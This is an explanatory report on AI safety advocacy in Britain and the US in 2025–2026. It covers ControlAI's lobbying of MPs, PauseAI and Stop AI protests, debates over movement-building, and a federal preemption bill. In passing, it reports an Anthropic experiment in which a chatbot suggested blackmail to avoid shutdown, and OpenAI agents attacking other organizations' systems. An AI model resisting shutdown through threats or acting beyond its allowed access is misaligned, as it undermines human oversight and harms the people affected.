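Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. Two years later, after a change of prime minister, the Labour government had still not introduced a bill. Some British advocates tried to influence the government by working in or near the AI Security Institute, relying on the trust of ministers and officials. ControlAI instead sent cold emails to lawmakers, told those who agreed to meet that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and asked for their public support.

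### The AI Security Institute after the renaming

After it was renamed in February 2025, the institute remained interested in AI that escapes human control. Kyle wrote in *Letter AI Security Institute* that the country "cannot afford to ignore" such risks.

The institute also kept its access to the prime minister, with its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, serving as an AI adviser to Keir Starmer, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). But in September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. This suggests that testing still depended on the developers' consent. The same month, Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that its request for a meeting with the institute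 had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

Think tanks such as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience try to influence the same government, partly through the dual-purpose measures that Whittlestone recommended. Private advice leaves little public record, so it is even harder to credit a think tank with a particular decision than to credit the institute.

The AI Security Institute has been cautious about discussing extinction in public. Gabriel Alfour, who designed ControlAI's campaign, complained that the institute's report on trends in AI did not mention it. The institute was more direct about loss of control in its *Technical primer* of November 2026. The primer describes a feedback loop in which more capable AI does more of the research that produces even more capable AI. If people were no longer needed at any stage, this would be "recursive self-improvement". The primer notes that progress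 might slow down as well as speed up, but warns that faster progress could bring forward AI that helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and leave too little time to test new models and make them safe.

The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, made a similar case in a letter to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November. They wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, and that clear signs of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was under way, as Self (2026) reported in *Burnham*. They described the possible result as "potentially significant consequences for harm". Readers who already knew the argument would understand how bad that could be, but those new to it might imagine widespread fraud. Soares would call the phrase cowardly only if de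 Zoete and Burnikell privately expected something much worse, and they said they were highly uncertain.

### ControlAI's four steps

ControlAI calls its strategy the Direct Institutional Plan. Alfour breaks it down into four steps:

- **Attention:** ControlAI reaches politicians through cold emails and the public through advertising.
- **Information:** Its staff brief politicians in person about superintelligence, extinction and possible laws. The evidence Alfour uses most is the one-sentence statement of 2023, which the heads of the leading labs signed.
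- **Persuasion:** The listener comes to care about the problem.
- **Action:** ControlAI finds something each politician can do, since most of them have little power on their own.

ControlAI puts almost no effort into the third step. Alfour argues that lawmakers already care about their own survival and everyone else's, but most have never heard that eminent scientists and the leaders of AI companies take the risk of extinction seriously. Once they know, he says, persuasion is the easiest part. If he is right, many advocates spent years worrying about how to make their message acceptable when they had hardly tried to deliver it.

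ControlAI began its campaign in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts. By February 2026 it had briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers, and 112 had publicly supported the campaign. It also credited its work with prompting two House of Lords debates in January 2026, one on extinction risk and one on a possible international moratorium on superintelligence. According to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI’s parliamentary outreach?*, the campaign had 125 supporters by 5 May. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. About three employees did this work full time. Across all countries, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers by March, including many in Canada and Germany, according to the *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026).

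About 48.5% of the politicians who met ControlAI and had not already supported the campaign went on to sign. This is useful evidence in the dispute over candor, which had relied heavily on anecdotes about dinners and book endorsements. But politicians who accept a meeting after a cold email are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues, so ControlAI could not expect the same rate across Parliament.

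The statement they signed is also milder than the briefings. It says that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, praises specialized AI for boosting "growth, innovation, and public services", and says that superintelligence would compromise national and global security. It asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation but does not mention a ban or a pause. A Labour MP could sign it without going beyond the party's manifesto, and the line about growth would suit a government that puts opportunity first.

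Luciana Berger, a Labour politician in the Lords and ControlAI's best-known parliamentary ally, also combined the two approaches. She told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would mean official recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, guardrails in place, and "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI industry.

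### Alfour's accusation

In February 2026 Alfour published an essay arguing that the AI safety community had spent a decade avoiding honest conversation about extinction. He attributed this to "the Spectre", his name for a shared unease that kept producing respectable alternatives to telling people the truth. The term did not refer to any particular person or group. An investor who fears extinction can put money into Anthropic, and an engineer can join a lab's safety team or an organization that tests models. A policy specialist can join a think tank that rarely mentions extinction to officials, and a philanthropist can fund any of them.

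Alfour wrote that each choice was defensible on its own, but that together they left the public and politicians uninformed while the companies got a head start. He had met the same attitude among donors, who repeatedly asked why he did not pursue a less awkward project. He replied that those projects did not work. He also said the 112 supporters proved wrong the policy experts who had told ControlAI that it could not talk to politicians about extinction, superintelligence or binding rules.

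Soares had made a similar argument about courage the year before, but Alfour could point to a longer list of serving legislators. His evidence refutes the claim that politicians will not listen to talk of extinction. It is less useful for judging whether they will listen to a demand to stop, because ControlAI's statement did not contain one.

### How much a signature is worth

A commenter on the essay counted only 35 members of the House of Commons among the 112, about 5% of its 650 seats. The rest were peers or members of the devolved legislatures. The commenter picked five of the MPs at random and searched for their statements on AI. One, Ben Lake, had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence, though he did not appear to treat AI as one of his main issues. For the other four, the commenter found either nothing or remarks on subjects such as deepfakes and data centers' effect on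 the climate.

The commenter also pointed out that 33 MPs had signed a motion that month about the harm chatbots might do to children and vulnerable adults, so getting 35 signatures on a statement critical of AI might show little more than a general dislike of the technology. And Lake's speech had drawn on experiments by Apollo, an organization that does the kind of model testing Alfour had dismissed as a distraction.

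Five MPs are a small sample, but Alfour did not name others who had made the subject a priority. He answered that he wrote his essay to show that advocates had avoided the subject and that their excuse was wrong, not to report on ControlAI's impact. He thought that people who believe in extinction risk and hide it are being dishonest, whatever the results. However, he had also written that alternatives to his approach "don't work", and to support that claim he needed to show that his own worked better.

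Others were more impressed. The director of CeSIA, a French group that does similar work, praised the result, and another reader thought the plan no longer looked like a desperate gamble. Perhaps the best objection came from a reader who divided political acts into "fake" and "real" ones. On this view, information may be enough to get a signature on a vague statement, but legislators must accept the reasoning behind a law before they will pass one that costs powerful companies a great deal of money, so ControlAI has only postponed the work of persuading them. Alfour replied that he wanted to build a sequence of public actions, each harder and more important than the last.

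lgonza and a co-author tried to judge the signatures against eight other British campaigns. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and they disclosed this. They found that ControlAI had recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year, among the fastest rates in the comparison. But they counted peers and devolved members for ControlAI, whereas two of the fastest rivals had counted only MPs. The table recalculates the rates for MPs alone from their figures.

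| Campaign | MPs who signed | Period | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | About 46 | 16 months | About 35 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 | About 5.5 years | About 35 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 | About 12 months | About 87 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate change law | 412 | 3.5 years | About 118 |

On this count ControlAI did about as well as Zero Hour and much worse than the People's Pledge and the Big Ask. In some ways its task was harder. The People's Pledge started with 61% public support for a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. The Big Ask had more than 100 organizations behind it, and MPs who backed it only had to add their names to a motion. Still, the Big Ask ended in the Climate Change Act of 2008, and lgonza acknowledges that many campaigns stall between winning support and changing the law.

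### The deepfake campaign

Alfour's critics also questioned whether ControlAI had itself been candid. Before the Direct Institutional Plan, ControlAI had run short campaigns on the Bletchley summit, the EU's AI Act and deepfakes, partly to get its funding started. Oliver Habryka called the deepfake campaign misleading. He thought it exaggerated the problem with selected statistics, and suspected that ControlAI mostly wanted to slow AI down and used deepfakes as a pretext.

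Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading. He said the web page made plain, accurate points, for example that anyone could make a deepfake from one photo or ten seconds of audio, and that people used deepfakes for fraud and sexual abuse. A separate report contained the full argument. He asked which passages had made deepfakes look worse than ControlAI believed them to be, and complained that Habryka had never sent him a detailed case.

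This is a reasonable reply to the charge of exaggeration, since Habryka gave few examples. It leaves ControlAI's motive unclear, because Alfour did not say how much the group worried about deepfakes. In his essay, he criticizes people who raise awareness of AI without mentioning extinction, and the deepfake campaign looks quite similar. Alfour partly conceded this in the comments, saying the essay was partly an argument against running more such campaigns.

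### From a statement to a bill

The next steps were harder, as Alfour had planned. On 18 March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's advice, to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment would let a minister order data centers or AI systems to shut down in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or many lives. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The Commons had not considered it by early May.

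On 8 September Sobel introduced a separate bill to prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". ControlAI drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, which notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to Stan's (2026) *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

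This partly answers the critics, because asking a prime minister to support a ban takes much more commitment than signing the original statement. Some supporters had also begun to argue for a ban themselves. Des Browne (2026), a former defense secretary, wrote that a prohibition was something "on which all governments should be able to agree". The government still rejected Sobel's bill.

In mid-September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also called for a comprehensive AI bill and a new system of oversight, warning that existing law could not manage the risks, according to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026). A human rights committee has its own reasons to want such a law, and the release of its report within days of the letter to Burnham does not show that ControlAI influenced it.

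The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said at Labour's conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the data centers to build it and because he thought copyright law made training the most advanced language models illegal. A lawyer interviewed for *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) said Narayan was overstating the law. Developers who train on unlicensed material risk a lawsuit from its owners, but the law does not forbid training itself, and developers could buy licenses.

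### Burnham's speech and its sources

*Andy Burnham's AI Question* (Manthorpe) reports that AI was not a priority for Burnham shortly before he became prime minister in July 2026. ControlAI had already won 125 supporters by then, but their support had not been enough to make AI a priority for him. By the end of September he had promised to put AI "centre stage" at the G20. On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and that humans must always keep control of AI.

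Burnham proposed four principles for an international agreement, which he called the Manchester Compact. Under the first, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should also disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check the developers' work, perhaps from inside the labs. Finally, AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham said he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) adds that the recent budget provided £500 million for testing advanced AI, for cyber defenses, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

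The evidence for the institute's influence is unusually direct. Burnham read two passages of its letter aloud and said his intervention "has come from the AI Security Institute", according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). He also asked the institute to publish proposals for international standards. The letter probably did not change his mind, since it arrived only the day before and he had already taken advice on what to say. It may mainly have supported a decision that earlier conversations had shaped. A prime minister also has good reason to cite government scientists in public, whoever else has influenced the policy.

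Burnham named the AI companies as another source. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier, and said that some people in the labs were worried about the pace and thought intervention was needed. This is some evidence against Alfour's view that ties with AI companies mainly serve to keep politicians uninformed, although the companies would also benefit from helping to write the rules.

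The link to ControlAI is weaker. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office at some point before May, and its *Campaign Statement* describes presenting a draft bill there. The September letter asked Burnham to use the G20, and he did. But his four principles do not include a prohibition, and the announcement from his office mentions the institute and the lab leaders but no campaign group. ControlAI had also focused on legislators who were not ministers. lgonza counted at least 530 documented ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters between late 2024 and late 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

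The campaign may have helped in a less visible way, by making extinction a normal subject in Parliament before the crisis. Liam Byrne, who questioned Burnham about AI improving itself without human involvement, said the principles echoed a report his own committee had published two weeks earlier. That report may also have influenced the principles, although similar ideas were circulating widely by then.

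Events alone, without either route, could explain much of the change. OpenAI's agents had attacked other organizations' systems over the summer, and in September an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, had put the chance of AI threatening human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. In November the government recorded more AI-assisted cyberattacks than in the previous six months combined, and one hit the Department for Work and Pensions. The institute probably contributed by helping Burnham interpret these events, and without it he would have relied more on what the companies told him.

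He did not announce an AI bill. The government promised an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Sobel had tried to change in March, but the amendment would only commit ministers to review whether the new cybersecurity rules should cover government services.

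## Protest and the attempt to build a mass movement, 2025 and 2026

ControlAI took its case directly to legislators and held no demonstrations. Other campaigners thought that even legislators who agreed with them would not act until voters pushed them, so in 2025 and 2026 they organized marches, hunger strikes and video campaigns. By June 2026 the largest AI safety protest had drawn about 300 people, although some videos each reached more than a million viewers.

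### The case for a movement

PauseAI's argument starts with a hypothetical politician who believes an excellent briefing but does nothing, because acting would anger an industry her government is courting and no voter has ever written to her about the issue. Da Rui and Fournes say they met a real case at their conference in Brussels in February 2026, where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them but asked for more public support.

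On this view, experts supply the argument, and the movement shows that voters will remember the issue at an election. Clumsy letters still count, because politicians give more weight to the number of letters than to their quality. Da Rui and Fournes borrow from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought politicians notice movements that display worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment.

Britain partly fits the argument, since the politicians who backed ControlAI did not get a government bill. But a politician who asks for more public support may just be declining politely. Burnham also changed course in November 2026 without a mass movement behind him. Da Rui and Fournes concede that countries restricted human cloning without a strong constituency demanding it, but they argue that the incentives to keep building AI are far stronger.

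A mass movement may also take too long to succeed. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, told Transformer that he takes hope from the British abolitionists, who changed public opinion quickly. But Parliament didn't ban the slave trade until 1807, 20 years after they formed their committee, and many people who fear superintelligence think they have less time than that.

### PauseAI's national groups

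PauseAI's first protest, in May 2023, involved a handful of people. Three years later, PauseAI had more than 15 national groups, and around 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. The groups run their own campaigns but must follow a shared code of conduct, and the global team can withdraw a group's right to use the PauseAI name.

In February 2026, PauseAI and groups that worry about AI's present harms jointly organized a protest march in London from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI put the turnout at 300.

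Much of the work is writing to politicians. Before the AI summit in India, 12 national groups ran a joint campaign that sent thousands of emails to representatives in 14 countries. The French group has more than 100 paying members and its own staff, and the German one has briefed over 40 members of the Bundestag. Da Rui and Fournes published these figures in a fundraising appeal and admit PauseAI could not measure how many people took part in its campaigns until recently.

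One of PauseAI's more concrete successes may have come from a modest request. In 2025 its British group wrote an open letter to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, which 60 policymakers signed. *Time*'s article about the letter established that Google had not let the UK's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. Google may have planned to do so anyway, but the embarrassment gave it a reason to.

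### Stop AI and the hunger strikes

Stop AI was willing to break the law, and its members blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco office several times. Police arrested some of them. In November 2025 an investigator from the city's public defender's office walked on stage at a public event to serve Sam Altman with a subpoena as a witness for the defense.

Two months earlier, a few activists in the Bay Area, Britain and India had gone on hunger strike. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, fasted outside Anthropic's office, and Michael Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's office in London. Trazzi told Transformer that a short PauseAI protest had left him frustrated, and that campaigners put pressure on a company "by coming every day, by actually being annoying".

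Trazzi wanted Hassabis to say publicly that he would pause if the other labs did. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he would be open to that, according to Stop The AI Race, the campaign Trazzi now speaks for. The strike may have helped get him asked the question. But Hassabis had already signed the extinction statement in 2023, and he gave up very little by answering yes.

### Marches for a conditional pause

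The campaign then took the same demand to other companies. On 21 March 2026 protesters marched in San Francisco from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI, asking each chief executive to commit to a pause that would begin once every other lab agreed. Stop The AI Race's event page lists 189 attendees. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026), a local television report, put the crowd outside Anthropic at "dozens". Both figures may be right, since some people could have joined later in the march, but the lower one comes from a reporter with no reason to inflate it.

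A second San Francisco march followed on 11 July. Sloan (2026) wrote in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that he came because the demand was so precise, and that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. The demand also answers the standard objection to a pause, that a company which stops alone falls behind.

A chief executive can make this promise and go on training models for years, because it takes effect only when every major competitor in the world has credibly joined. By the end of July, lab leaders were saying similar things without prompting from protesters. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development, and that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. Axios attributed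 the change mainly to a summer of unsettling advances in AI.

Soares and Yudkowsky's supporters planned a much larger protest, a march on Washington that would go ahead once 100,000 people had pledged to come. Around the middle of 2026, a little over 1,000 had pledged. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, once suggested that such numbers are low because people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

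### Paid videos and Team Human

Online video reached far more people. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported that all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had a total of just over 8,000 views. A video that ControlAI paid another creator to make got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science program SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million.

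The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 such projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program in Berkeley, supported about a dozen experienced creators. It required that 60% of what they posted during the program deal with AI's effects on society, which could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe.

View counts don't measure whether anyone changed their mind, and the creators don't always agree with their sponsors. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, told the newspaper that he leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". The format also rewards exaggeration. Drew Spartz made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down, and it flopped at first. He then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper, and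 the video reached 10 million views. Choosing a title to attract clicks is hard to reconcile with Soares's advice that advocates say what they believe.

In October 2026 the Center for AI Safety's newsletter announced Team Human, which *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a public movement for an international agreement to slow down AI. This was quite a change from 2023, when the center wrote one careful sentence that lab chiefs could sign. It now promised to deliver the public's signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

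Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* makes a single demand, "slow down AI", and cites the Statement on Superintelligence in support. Team Human wants governments to track specialized chips, and it wants the United States, China and other major countries to slow down together, with a watchdog modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The campaign says its creators have more than 300 million subscribers, of whom 83.1 million subscribe to Mark Rober, who makes engineering videos. Many people subscribe to several of the channels, so the number of separate people must be lower, and subscribing to a channel doesn't mean agreeing with the campaign. A count of signatures would be a better measure of support, but the campaign was not displaying one in early October.

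### Leicht's case against a movement

Anton Leicht had advised against nearly all of this. He published *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in early September 2025, two weeks before Soares and Yudkowsky's book came out, and urged funders to avoid movement-building altogether.

Leicht's first worry was that organizers would have to recruit people through their fears about jobs, the environment or big technology companies, because arguments about loss of control had been on magazine covers for years without becoming a political cause. He expected these other concerns to take over the movement because they are easier to campaign on.

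A fair amount of evidence suggests that many people are drawn to the movement by concerns other than extinction. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on da Rui and Fournes, estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other grievances. Two of the three creators whom Team Human quotes at length signed for reasons such as the environment and misinformation. PauseAI's second international campaign used fears about employment to draw people in.

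PauseAI reports that at a citizens' assembly after the London march, people who had come because of AI's present harms ended up supporting a pause. This is the organizers' own account, and the participants had just spent an afternoon marching with them. Still, it suggests that people with different motives can support the same demand, at least when organizers keep repeating it.

Leicht also doubted that any demand would stay useful for long. A movement for a pause at the level of GPT-4, or for a fixed limit on training, would have been out of date by 2025. Specialists can drop a proposal when the technology changes, but people who have marched for it may see that as betrayal. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone can see whether deaths are falling. Nobody can count reductions in extinction risk, and some apparent victories, such as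 companies keeping their strongest models for internal use, could make things worse.

This is a good argument against marching for a number. "Slow down" will not go out of date in the same way, but it is vague, so a government can satisfy people who want AI regulation with rules that hardly reduce the danger. Da Rui and Fournes say a pause is only an instrument and that they would back a better one if it appeared. They also say a movement cannot rally behind a hedged set of options, which comes close to conceding that switching to another demand would be difficult.

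Leicht's third objection was that if foundations recruited activists, officials might dismiss spontaneous opposition too. Senators abandoned the moratorium on state AI laws because they thought the angry calls came from ordinary voters. He argued that politicians care about 5,000 activists mainly as a sign that many more people feel the same way, which they no longer are if a foundation recruited them. Leicht said that senior officials in the administration were already watching where safety groups got their money.

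In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave critics plenty to cite when it launched its Protect What's Human campaign. The institute put an initial six- or seven-figure sum into each state it targeted, according to *FLI launches multimillion dollar nationwide AI regulation campaign* (2026). The campaign's messages concerned children, jobs and health care. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's bad opinion of AI.

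Leicht proposed instead a set of narrow groups, each speaking for a real constituency such as artists or workers, with Encode as the model. But in April 2026 the Washington Examiner attacked Encode, a youth organization, over its donors and its methods in Republican states. Although narrow, Encode was about as exposed to the charge as a mass movement would have been, so any group that spends money on politics may face it. Leicht argues more convincingly that groups will have an easier time answering the charge if they disclose their donors and can produce local people who agree with them.

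Humans in Control is trying to produce those people. Vael Gates founded the group in January 2026, and Jon Warnow took over in August. It wants to make AI safeguards a meaningful issue in the 2028 election, and ultimately wants a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. It shares Leicht's concern about drift. It lists among its own risks that volunteers may campaign for policies that do nothing about the dangers it cares about, and it hopes to prevent this through training and written agreements.

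### Research on radical groups

A movement also attracts people whose methods embarrass its other members. Sociologists call the most confrontational part its radical flank. It might make moderates look more reasonable, or it might discredit the whole movement.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants all read the same description of a moderate group, along with a description of another group in the same movement whose tactics or aims varied. People supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics such as destroying property. They saw the moderates as less radical by contrast and identified with them more. Radical aims alone did not have this effect.

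In *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, Ostarek, Simpson, Rogers and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. They surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, for about a week in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from about 50% to about 53%. The survey had no comparison group that missed the protests, so something else in the news could have contributed.

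Cathy Rogers, one of the researchers, works at Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements. She gave Transformer another British example, Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads in 2021. The public disliked the tactics and the group said it had failed, but Social Change Lab credits it with drawing attention to home insulation, after which more moderate groups won policy changes.

In six other experiments, reported in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found that participants supported a movement less when its protests were more extreme. The two sets of results are compatible, because a blockade can lower support for the people who carry it out and for the movement as a whole while helping a related group that the public can tell apart from them.

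That condition is the main obstacle to applying the research to AI. Friends of the Earth had been famous in Britain for decades, and participants in the experiments read a description of each group, but few voters could tell PauseAI from Stop AI, or either of them from the Center for AI Safety. Leicht acknowledged the research on this effect but thought safety groups would not benefit, partly because movement-builders and policy organizations often share funders. A Saturday walk by 189 people also does not dominate the news for days, as a blocked motorway does. All these studies measured public opinion, whereas policy groups depend on whether officials will still meet them.

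### Threats and violence

In November 2025 OpenAI's San Francisco offices went into lockdown over a threat that an activist had reportedly made. Transformer reported that the activist was said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned any form of violence in public statements.

In 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a Substack writer using the alleged attacker's name had discussed Soares and Yudkowsky's book, and that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the incendiary rhetoric of "doomers". That discussion doesn't show that the book caused the attack, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in blaming its critics. But advocates who tell the public that a few companies may kill everyone should expect that someone will eventually take this as a reason for violence, however often they recommend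 treaties instead.

Research on the American civil rights era suggests that violence can lose a cause substantial support. In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6% to 2.5%. To estimate the effect of violent protests in 1968, Wasow used rainfall, which keeps people off the streets for reasons unrelated to their politics. He found that the violence probably moved 1.5% to 7.9% of white voters toward the Republicans. The direction of the effect probably applies to a single attack on a house, but the figures don't, because those protests involved many people and a conflict that every voter knew about.

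PauseAI treats being associated with violence as the one failure it might not survive. Da Rui and Fournes call such an association reversible if the organization acts fast and "catastrophic if not". PauseAI promises to publicly disown anyone who advocates violence and refuses to ally with groups it expects to encourage violence. It can stop a chapter that breaks these rules from using its name, but it has no similar control over sympathizers outside the organization.

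## Whether to trade state laws for federal safety rules, June to December 2026

In June 2026, two members of the House of Representatives proposed that the federal government regulate catastrophic risk from the most advanced AI systems, and that states lose the power to regulate how companies develop AI models for three years. Unlike the preemption attempts of 2025, the proposal offered safety advocates something substantial in return for giving up state laws.

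Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption and eventually persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that Trahan wrote that she was moved by the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model Anthropic had announced in April. On 4 June, Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, a text that legislators publish for comment before introducing a bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft ran to 269 pages and that two more members from each party joined in releasing it.

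### What the draft offered

The main duties fell on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists them:

- They would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework would explain how they assess catastrophic risk, protect their models from theft and decide whether to deploy a model, including for use inside the company.
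- With each new frontier model, they would publish a report on its risks and what they had done about them. Smaller frontier developers would have to do this too.
- They would report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- They would hire a licensed outside auditor to check that they followed their framework and that it was good enough.

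Fines could have reached $1 million a day. The draft would also have established CAISI, the federal testing center, in statute and given it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. CAISI would have left NIST, gained the power to pay technical experts more than ordinary civil servants earn, and licensed the auditors.

California, New York and Illinois already had similar rules, and the draft copied some of California's almost word for word. Bullock, who works at LawAI, still thought the federal version would be a large improvement, because federal agencies can write detailed regulations and have the staff to enforce them. Illinois requires audits but says little about what makes a good one, and the AI company pays its auditor. Bullock expected auditors there to compete to give their customers the least trouble. CAISI could set conflict-of-interest rules and take away a lax auditor's license.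 xAI complies with California's law by publishing a very general safety framework, and the state cannot do much about it. The Commerce Department could set a minimum standard for these frameworks.

He also wanted the government to start building expertise early. If AI becomes a serious national security problem within ten years, or even two, only the federal government will be able to regulate it properly, and an agency cannot learn to do that in a few months.

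The draft had a large gap, though. CAISI could punish a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but it was unclear what would happen if the auditor found the company's precautions inadequate. The plan also depended on the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, had shown little interest in AI safety. Bullock answered that the legal powers would at least exist if the government later wanted to use them.

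### Which state laws would have survived

The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. Development meant nearly everything a company does before release, including training a model, fine-tuning it and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. The draft exempted laws that apply to everyone, lawsuits under common law, and rules on how people use or deploy AI.

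The draft could have overridden one part of a state law and left another in force. Texas's AI law, TRAIGA, forbids companies to develop AI systems with the intent to produce child sexual abuse material. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly have overridden that prohibition, although ordinary criminal law would still have applied. TRAIGA also requires government agencies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and that rule would probably have survived because it concerns use.

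Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act was harder to classify. It regulates chatbot operators, which sounds like regulating deployment, but operators may be able to comply only by changing how a model is trained. Bullock expected judges to look at a law's practical effect, as the Supreme Court did when it struck down a California restriction on pig meat because the sales ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". Under that approach Idaho's law might have been preempted, but this was uncertain because no existing preemption statute used the phrase "specifically regulating".

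Mollenkamp of Roll Call reported that, according to Trahan's office, the draft would override not only state laws on catastrophic risk but also California's AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. Bullock thought an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community would have supported the draft or stayed neutral if it had only replaced state laws on catastrophic risk with equivalent federal ones.

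He worried even more about laws that did not exist yet. Advocates had always seen the first state laws as a foundation and expected states to pass stronger ones from 2027 to 2029, as the risks became harder to deny, but the draft would have blocked those. Bullock feared that it might lock in the 2026 rules indefinitely. That seems too strong, since the preemption would have expired after three years, though three years is a long time in AI and Congress could have extended it.

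### Campaign, conditions and repair

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) began its campaign against Trahan's plan before most people could read it. In May, ARI, Encode, Public Citizen, Demand Progress and others launched a Massachusetts petition that gathered more than 4,000 signatures. More than forty groups wrote to Trahan. ARI then bought advertisements in her district urging constituents to call her (MacKenzie, *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*). Brad Carson, ARI's president, said "Big Tech and the Trump Administration would love" to see a Democrat advance their plan. He thought Congress had many ways to pass AI safeguards without sacrificing state protections for children, civil rights and privacy.

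The advertisements did not mention the safety benefits of a federal law. They linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, and one ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children. ARI's announcement treats Trahan's bill as a work in progress, so ARI probably could not have assessed the bill's unpublished safety provisions when the campaign began. For the same reason, it could not know how much the bill would preempt, yet it told voters to oppose "a ban on state AI legislation". The June draft was considerably narrower than a ban.

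The House Democrats' commission on AI also rejected the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups.

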